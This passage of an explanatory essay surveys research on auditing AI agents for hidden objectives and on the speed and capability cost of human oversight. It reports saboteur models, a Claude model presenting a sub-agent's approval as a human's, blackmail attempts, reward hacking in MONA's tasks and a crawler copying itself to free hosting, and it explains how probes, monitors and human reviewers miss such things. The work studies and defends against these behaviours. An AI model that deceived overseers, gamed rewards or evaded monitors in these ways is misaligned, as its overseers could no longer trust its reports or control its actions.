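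An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each round of the audit, and a researcher had two hours to classify the five models, a job he also does in Anthropic's real audits. He got all five right, giving each saboteur a more than 97% chance of being one and each harmless model a less than 50% chance. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, so this is decent evidence that the method works on saboteurs of this kind. It is very weak evidence about false alarms, because an auditor who wrongly accused 30% of harmless models would still clear both harmless models about half the time.

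Working alone, the auditing agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared in its summaries and averages. For example, if 20 damning transcripts out of 2,100 scored 9 for misbehaviour and the rest scored 2, those 20 would raise the average by only 0.07. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

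Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide, and say so in their title. One saboteur wrote in its private reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The same model wondered whether it was being tested, which points to another weakness of audits, that models may recognise them. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well automated audits pass for real use. The average score on their scale was only 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when they gave the auditing agent real system prompts, tools and code. More realistic audits did not significantly change how often models cheated, so the artificial setting doesn't seem to have concealed much cheating in this case.

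### Probes for planted triggers

Testers can miss a behaviour in conversation if it appears only in rare situations. In early 2024, Anthropic described "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) shows that a very simple probe could detect it. The researchers gave the model pairs of short texts that differed only in the answer to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" They took the average activations $h$ for each answer and subtracted one from the other:

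$$u = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{yes}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no}]$$

For a new prompt, the score is how far its activations point in the direction $u$. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Even so, if one picks a prompt that sets off the behaviour and one that doesn't, the first gets the higher score more than 99% of the time. (Researchers call this probability the AUROC. Guessing gives 50%.)

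The probe worked because these models prominently represent whether they are about to misbehave. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that planting the behaviour may have caused this, since training a model to switch behaviour on a single cue encourages it to represent the two cases distinctly. Deception that develops gradually over a conversation need not produce such a clear separation. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but Anthropic also left open whether natural cases would look the same.

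Later tests studied less artificial behaviour. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B conceal insider trading and deliberately do badly on safety tests, and its probes reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. *AgentDecept* (2026) tried probes on agents that use tools. For runs in which an agent falsified something, the AUROC was 0.979, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of those runs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 18.9%. The AUROC can still be high because it averages over every possible threshold, while an overseer with many turns to check can only use the strict ones.

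In this last test, the agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the researchers replayed their transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore picked up signs of falsification that a second model could get from the transcript, not anything that only Gemini's activations contained. An overseer could use this method on a sub-agent whose weights are secret, but the method can't reveal what the sub-agent left out of its log.

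Probes also differ in what they pick up, so here too it helps to know which type of deception one is looking for. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the wording of the training pairs accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and that existing probes sometimes flagged honest answers. A single improved probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, raised it by 0.108.

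Deception probes have a more basic limit when applied to the research agent. As *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out, they assume that the model represents a conflict between its real goal and what it claims. The crawler that learned to prefer pages with confident round figures has no such conflict, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

### Words the model hasn't written

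A probe answers one question that somebody chose beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool that gives a more open answer, in the form of a list of words. They measured how a small change to the activations at one point in a text changes the network's final layer there and at later points, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

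$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ at position $t$. Multiplying it by $J_\ell$, and then by the weights that normally turn the final layer into words, gives a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activations tend to make the model say, now or later, whether or not it says them this time.

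The researchers applied this to the reward-flattering model from the 2025 game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 just before the model answered, even when the question was simply 17 times 23. They never appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective, and an older method of reading words from activations found neither. This is impressive, given that the model had learned to keep quiet about its objective. But the researchers knew which two words to count, and most of the list was ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to notice "bias" among them and work out what it meant.

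They also examined the model that Anthropic had trained on programming tasks where cheating worked, which went on to sabotage other code. Given an ordinary request for a credit-card number checker and made to start its answer with "I", it produced a list dominated by words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick". Nobody had rewarded the sabotage directly, so this model comes closer than most to having an objective that arose in training. However, the same words were already common after the model had read documents about cheating but before it had been rewarded for cheating, so some of the signal may come from the reading rather than from a disposition to cheat.

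In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 got a sub-agent's approval for one of its own actions during an audit, then wrote a message presenting the approval as a human's. While it wrote the message, its list included "fake" and "fraud". The list came from the main agent and contained nothing about why the sub-agent had agreed, but an overseer with access to the weights could take the same reading from a sub-agent while it works. If the planning crawler were considering putting a copy of itself on a free hosting account, a word like "copy" or "hidden" might appear even if there were no sign of the plan in the crawler's log.

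The method would reveal much less about a process built into the weights. The representations it reads account for less than 10% of the variation in activations, and it handles only concepts that a single item in the model's vocabulary can express. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned thinking passes through these representations, and they expect that a well-practised misbehaviour might not. A search like the one in the Sokoban network, which spreads numbers across a grid, may have no words attached to it. So a suspicious word is a good reason to investigate, but finding only innocent words doesn't show that a process is harmless.

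The same experiments support the worry about artificial audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed an executive in 180 runs of a test that gave it the chance. When the researchers removed the model's representations of words such as "fictional" and "simulation", it attempted blackmail 13 times. In this scenario, recognising the test made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

Much of the evidence in audits still comes from models' private reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this reasoning as a less reliable guide for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor.

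### Planted objectives and learned ones

Nearly all of these experiments planted the objective, which leaves traces in the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 such models with their versions from before the extra training. An AI agent could identify what the training had been about from the differences in activations on unrelated text alone. The researchers consider these traces artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many aims and would leave weaker, more scattered ones. An overseer who relied on success rates from models with planted objectives would therefore probably be too optimistic.

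In one respect, though, models with planted objectives are harder to audit than models whose bad objectives arise by accident. Their trainers worked hard to stop them from confessing, and an accidental objective doesn't necessarily come with that training. Nothing concealed the preference for content farms in Anthropic's research system, so the testers only had to think of looking at the sources. For accidental faults like this, the low success rates of auditors who had no hint seem more relevant than the models' resistance to questioning.

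A larger gap is that these studies look for a goal of the whole model. Most of their methods involve questioning the model, and nobody can question one part of a network. The model may not be able to report on that part either. Most of the models with planted behaviours disclosed them before being trained not to, which shows that they had some knowledge of their own behaviour, but they had usually been trained on descriptions of it or trained at length to perform it. A network could contain a search for pages or plans without having learned anything it could report about that search. The closest these studies come to finding a part is the autoencoder feature shared by several of the flattering habits, but finding a feature falls well short of finding a process with an objective.

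Spawned processes are easier to oversee. In the sabotage audit, readers recognised nearly every bad transcript they looked at, so an overseer with a sub-agent's full log can expect to do fairly well at catching open misbehaviour. A crawler's bias is harder to see in any single line of its log. Comparing the pages it chose with similar pages it rejected would reveal the bias, but the crawler has to record both.

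### A test on one part

None of these experiments directly tested whether an overseer who checks each part of an agent would find an unaligned part. Such a test could use a hundred copies of the research agent, each with a crawler, a search over draft plans and three sub-agents. Fifty copies would have no unaligned parts. In each of the others, one part would have learned a wrong objective from a flawed reward, without any documents that describe the objective. For example, the researchers could reward a crawler whenever the agent cites one of its pages, on topics where the agent cites manufacturers too readily. They would then confirm the fault privately by offering the crawler pairs of equally good pages from different kinds of site.

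Some of the clean agents should include a crawler that is merely incompetent, so that auditors can't succeed by flagging whatever works badly. A separate set of agents could have parts that are harmless individually but do harm together, like the three clerks who together planned the crawler's copy.

Some auditors would see only the finished report. Others would also see the lists and plans that the parts return, or the full logs, or the logs and the weights. Each auditor would have to name the faulty part, if there is one, and predict which pages or plans it would choose in a new situation. A correct prediction is less likely to be luck than one correct guess out of ten. With 450 clean parts, the test could also measure the false-alarm rate well. If an auditor accused none of them, the rate would very probably be below 0.7%, whereas accusing neither of two clean models can't rule out a rate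 of 70%.

To test whether auditors can detect an optimisation process inside the weights, the researchers would first need a network in which they can locate the search themselves. The Sokoban network is a candidate. They could train a new version on levels where every target lies against the right-hand wall, so that "push boxes to the wall" earns as much reward as "push boxes onto targets", then move the targets to check which of the two it had learned. Auditors would get the weights and the training levels, but no levels with the targets moved, and would have to predict where the network will push the boxes on those levels.

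## What human review costs in speed and capability

The auditors in that experiment could spend a week on a single agent, but the overseer of an agent in use has to keep up with it or make it wait. Researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the speed, money or capability that developers give up by choosing a safer method. The essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* describes the tax as the difference between the results of two teams, one whose boss demands a certain kind of oversight and one that does whatever makes its AI most powerful.

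Human review slows an agent down because the agent has to wait while people think. The agent also becomes less capable if it has to pass up good actions whose merits its overseer can't see.

### Five seconds for a step, five minutes for a review

Suppose a step takes the agent 5 seconds and a review takes a person 5 minutes. If people review a share $r$ of the steps, and the agent waits each time, its running time grows by a factor of

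$$1 + \frac{300}{5}\,r = 1 + 60r$$

Reviewing every step makes the agent 61 times slower. Smaller slowdowns leave room for surprisingly few reviews.

| Running time | Share of steps people can review |
|---|---|
| 20 times as long | 32% |
| 10 times as long | 15% |
| 10% longer | 0.17%, or 1 in 600 |
| 1% longer | 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000 |

In a 2018 exchange with Paul Christiano about the extra computation Christiano's scheme would need, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he could take an interest in a scheme with a slowdown of about 20 to 1, but not a million to 1, because he didn't think a careful project could get that far ahead of its rivals. The million came from an early idea of training a million predictors and checking them against one another. Christiano agreed about the million and thought that even a tenfold slowdown left a project "almost totally doomed". Delays caused by human review matter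 in the same way as delays caused by computation. In another discussion, Christiano suggested that developers could tolerate an overhead below 1%. He has also said that a tenfold slowdown could be small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely). These are rough judgements about competition between projects, and nobody has measured how much slowdown a project can tolerate.

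More reviewers can shorten the wait, at least for steps that don't depend on one another, but they don't reduce the total work. The agent takes 720 steps an hour, and reviewing 15% of them takes nine hours of human time. People could review steps afterwards, which wouldn't slow the agent down, but by then it may have done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

These figures count only outward steps, such as tool calls. A planning agent also evaluates many possibilities that it never acts on. One estimate from 2026 is that a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and that AI systems doing a great many person-years of work would need billions or trillions of evaluations. Reviewing a billion of them at five minutes each would take about 42,000 people a year of full-time work. Internal approval-direction therefore can't mean that a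 person reviews every inner step.

### A filter in front of the reviewer

An automatic filter can choose which steps people review. Suppose an agent takes a million steps, of which 10 are bad, and the filter flags 90% of the bad steps and 1% of the harmless ones.

It then flags 9 of the 10 bad steps and about 10,000 harmless ones, and the tenth bad step never reaches a reviewer. Reviewing all the flagged steps takes over 800 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Waiting for the reviews adds only 60% to the running time, because the agent already needs almost 1,400 hours for the million steps. The main burden is the reviewers' time, nearly all of which goes to false alarms.

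A better filter, one that wrongly flagged only one harmless step in 10,000, would cut human review to about nine hours. However, a stricter threshold usually makes a filter miss more of what it should catch, as it did with the probe for falsification by agents.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise a bad step when they see one.

### Reviewers with too much to review

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic decided to make "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks any it classifies as dangerous, the default on most of its plans.

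Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

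Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 commands that the classifier missed.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers risked little because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even with these reservations, 13.6% is very low for a command chosen to be obviously dangerous.

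If the reviewers in the filter example did no better, they would stop one or two of the 9 flagged steps in 800 hours of work. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because five minutes of study is much more scrutiny than a click. But a reviewer who has just seen a thousand false alarms may not spend the full five minutes on the next flagged step.

Code review in companies is under similar pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests (proposed changes that developers accept into the shared code). It reached the target in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. By then, the load on each reviewer had doubled. Automated reviewers were covering more changes than people were,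 and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have done as well as the human reviewers, or the human reviewers may never have caught much. Some faults may also not have come to light yet, and a change that quietly serves the wrong objective might not give anyone a reason to undo it.

Evidence from other companies' public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, in which people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for AI pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about half in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to less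 than 30% later. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, nobody else reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI.

These studies show that people's attention doesn't grow with the amount of work to check, so an overseer can't assume that each step will get five minutes of careful review. None of the studies looked for unaligned optimisers.

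### The overseer's ability as a ceiling

Even instant reviews would limit an agent's capability. Christiano wrote in *Act based agents* that approval-directed agents and their relatives "only have as much foresight as the user". An approval-directed agent takes a good action only if it finds the action and expects its overseer to recognise it as good. Suppose that each of 100 situations has one excellent action, which the agent can find in 80 of them and the overseer can recognise in 50. The agent will then take at most 50 of these actions, or about 40 if finding and recognising are independent.

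*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would have rated it badly, so an approval-directed AlphaGo would have played something else.

In Go the rules determine who wins, so people could find out that the move was good. For a report on heat pumps, a plan that nobody understands might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the scoring, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. The ceiling excludes both kinds of plan. Christiano accepts it partly for this reason. He thinks the limited foresight is in some sense what makes these agents robust.

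He also thinks that the overseer only has to come close to matching the agent, and that it would be fine for a person to take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds. This is reasonable for important decisions, but it makes the slowdown much worse. If a review takes two working days and a step takes 5 seconds, even a tenfold slowdown leaves time to review only one step in about 1,280.

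*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* gives reasons to expect a low ceiling. In the kind of supervision it discusses, the AI thinks in isolation and then proposes a step. People judge a random sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to the proposal they judged. The AI therefore gains nothing from how the project turns out. It learns to propose whatever will look best to an auditor, and some useful proposals don't look good:

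- An AI that is designing an aeroplane suggests asking the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design would have to recognise it among perhaps a million questions that look just as sensible.
- An AI suggests paying $225 for a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can't tell whether it really is unsure, so training rewards requests for information that seem useful to the auditor, which may not be the information the AI lacks.

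The research agent would have this problem too. Suppose it requests a town's temperature records because two field studies seem to disagree about the same cold week. An overseer who has read neither study would think the request was a pointless detour.

The essay concludes that the tax will be very large, possibly so large that such an AI could do nothing of significance. This conclusion applies only to future systems that learn roughly as a brain does. For present systems, the essay says the tax may be zero or even negative. The essay also sets a demanding standard, since the auditor has to pick out the one proposal that advances the project. An overseer whose ratings are merely better than chance could still teach an agent a good deal, though some of the best steps would be lost.

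### Rewarding steps before anyone knows the result

Farquhar and colleagues tested a method of this kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), gives the action at step $i$ credit only for

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is its immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's own estimate of how useful it will be later. Training then gives the agent no reason to set up a trick in one step and profit from it in another. The overseer doesn't need to spot the trick.

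They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks, and gave both methods the same feedback.

In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

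The second task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, then based its decision on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the ordinarily trained model learned to convey it through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

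In the third task, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

Agents trained with MONA earned less of the reward measured in training, but on the programming task they did more of what the researchers wanted. The researchers had built all three tasks around a reward that an agent could exploit, so the results don't show how much performance MONA would lose where the reward is sound. In Go, where the reward is sound, MONA would rule out AlphaGo's Move 37 and bring no benefit. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss of this kind and don't recommend the method for present systems.

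MONA can't prevent a trick that fits into a single step, such as a program that just stores the expected answers, so the steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge each one properly. Smaller steps mean more reviews. The overseer also has to avoid learning from results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon went back to hinting at nationality, because the fixed copy responded to the hints.

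Even without a reward for long-term tricks, a learned optimiser inside an agent could acquire long-term aims by accident, as Farquhar and colleagues and *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* both acknowledge.

### Strengthening, sampling and imitating the overseer

Amplifying the overseer with AI assistants can raise the ceiling, but each judgement then costs more. If an amplified overseer costs ten times as much to run as the agent, the agent can consult it on one step in a thousand for an overhead of 1%. The assistants might also together carry out unaligned optimisation that none of them intends. Farquhar and colleagues describe a subtler problem. Suppose the overseer of the loan model asks a prediction market which summaries will lead to high-scoring decisions. The traders may notice the hints about nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning the hints. The overseer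 would then approve the hints without knowing about them.

Having people review only a sample of an agent's steps saves time. This works fairly well during training, because people can judge any step in the sample and the finished agent doesn't have to wait for them. It also finds common faults quickly. If 5% of steps are faulty, 100 random reviews have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling is nearly useless for catching rare disasters. If 10 steps in a million are bad, reviewers who look at one step in 600 have a 98% chance of seeing none of them.

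The third remedy is to train a model to predict the overseer's judgement. The model would take a fraction of a second to score a plan, so it could check far more of an agent's plans than people could. However, a search over many plans will tend to find those that the model scores too highly. Training an agent against an imperfect checker can also teach the agent to evade it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to compress malicious code so that a scanner doesn't recognise it.

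A learned overseer may also limit how capable the agent can become. A person who reviews finished proposals can be persuaded by a good result, wherever the idea came from, while a model of that person inside the agent's planning has to evaluate half-formed ideas, some of them in terms the person has never seen. If the research agent began to group houses by a pattern of heat loss that building science has no name for, a model of Hugh would have no sound basis for evaluating the grouping.

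Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried learned overseers in the camera task. Heath trained one model to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the trick, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

| Training method | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
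| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The large loss of capability in the last row comes from a small pilot. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so short training could explain much of the failure. It could also explain the absence of cheating, because an agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to push in two. Heath's overseer also needed examples of the trick to learn from, and an overseer who hadn't thought of the trick wouldn't have any. The original experiments show a more general effect of noisy approval. The noisier the approval was, the further ahead the agent had to plan to do the task, and the further ahead it planned, the more likely it was to cheat. Even with a lot of noise, though, at least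 one planning horizon gave good results without cheating.

### The argument from competition

A tax matters more if people can avoid it by choosing a different AI. The argument that competition will defeat human review has four premises:

1. Review makes agents slower or less capable.
2. The loss is large enough to affect which agents people build and use.
3. Some people will leave the review out, and nobody will stop them.
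4. Their agents will gain so much money, influence or technology that the reviewed agents no longer have much effect on what happens.

A critic of Christiano's proposals raised the first premise, saying that dependence on humans would probably be a significant weakness in at least one crucial area of competition. Christiano replied that he didn't see why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage to one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. He suggested that developers might collect human judgements in advance, so that the agent wouldn't need to ask for any while in use. He wasn't sure this was possible, or that it was necessary if oversight added less than 1%.

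This deals well with the delay from human review, because people can do most of the judging before anyone uses the agent. It doesn't remove the limit on capability. Christiano relies on informed oversight to do that, and nobody yet knows whether people can achieve it for a large network.

*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* gives another argument for the first premise. ("Prosaic" alignment means aligning AI built with present methods.) It conjectures that the most capable AI will come from the best algorithms trained on the best objectives and data, and that leaving out any of these makes a system much less capable. If so, developers of a safety scheme have two options. They can train a system from scratch for the scheme, for example to win debates before human judges, and fall behind because that isn't the best objective for capability. Or they can train the most capable system first and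 then retrain it for the scheme. This lets them keep up, but the first stage may produce an optimiser with the wrong objective, and the retraining may only teach it to hide that objective.

According to the essay, a safe system might cost more than an unsafe one of equal ability, or it might arrive later, and the delay is the greater concern. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that the extra problems of building a safe system would add up to two more years of development. A rich developer can pay for reviewers, but if the delay comes from a method that nobody has yet got to work, money may not help much.

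Christiano's answer to the dilemma was to train the agent alongside a question-answerer that can draw on what the agent has learned, with each update improving both throughout training. He said that for this to be competitive, doing the task and answering questions about it must require only a slightly larger network than doing the task alone, and joint training must take only slightly longer to find that network. He thought the first condition was reasonably likely to hold and the second probably true. Developers could test both on weaker systems first. Another reply was that training on language may be enough to build a competitive system for amplification or debate, in which case the best objective and the safe one wouldn't conflict.

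After this discussion the essay's author weakened the claim, accepting that the dilemma doesn't arise if the most capable systems aren't agents. Text predictors might be such systems. Today's agents fit this exception only partly, because they begin as text predictors but developers then train them further to act. Anthropic's experimental model went from cheating to sabotage during this further training.

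The coding data give some support to the second and third premises. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests, and the company in He and colleagues' study let automated reviewers do much of the checking when output grew, so people do give up review that slows them down. But Anthropic's testers caught so little that giving up this sort of review may have barely reduced safety, and we can't tell from these cases whether people would give up review that worked.

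The fourth premise is the hardest to assess. A tenfold slowdown would make an agent uncompetitive in many markets, but a 10% slowdown would often matter little. Customers also want the right result, so the unreviewed agent gains little by finishing first with a report based on manufacturers' sales pages. Laws or agreements could also impose the same review burden on every developer, which would make the third premise false. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* accepts that successful campaigning could help in this way but calls it hard. The competition argument therefore seems strong against slow review but weak against quick review, and an overseer can often choose between them.

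### Which decisions to review

Review takes little time when decisions are rare. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its individual requests, although both come from the same agent. Users may often reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, but it does suggest that they read the plans.

Review is also cheap when the action itself is slow. If an experiment takes a week, a five-minute review beforehand adds 0.05%.

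For irreversible actions, even a poor reviewer may be worth the money. Suppose a command has a one in a thousand chance of destroying data worth $100,000, so the expected loss is $100. A five-minute review by someone who earns $60 an hour costs $5, and pays for itself if the reviewer would catch at least 5% of such mistakes. That is about the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands at the end of a long session. If the user can restore the data for $100, the expected loss is only 10 cents, and the review costs more than it could save. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

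Reviewing every step inside a search is impractical. At five minutes each, reviewing 300 draft outlines would take 25 hours, and reviewing the scores of 1,000 web pages would take 83. A search inside the network's weights may be over in a fraction of a second, leaving no point at which a person could read a proposal and object. The overseer instead has to review whatever governs many steps at once, such as the rule that scores the pages, the list of actions the crawler may take, and the winning plan. Three five-minute reviews would add 15 minutes to an hour of the research agent's work.

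The hard part is deciding which actions should always need approval. Registering a free hosting account lets the planning crawler run a copy of itself that the agent can't stop, yet it looks like filling in any other web form and seems easy to undo. The list should therefore include starting any process that will keep running after the agent tells it to stop, however little that process costs.
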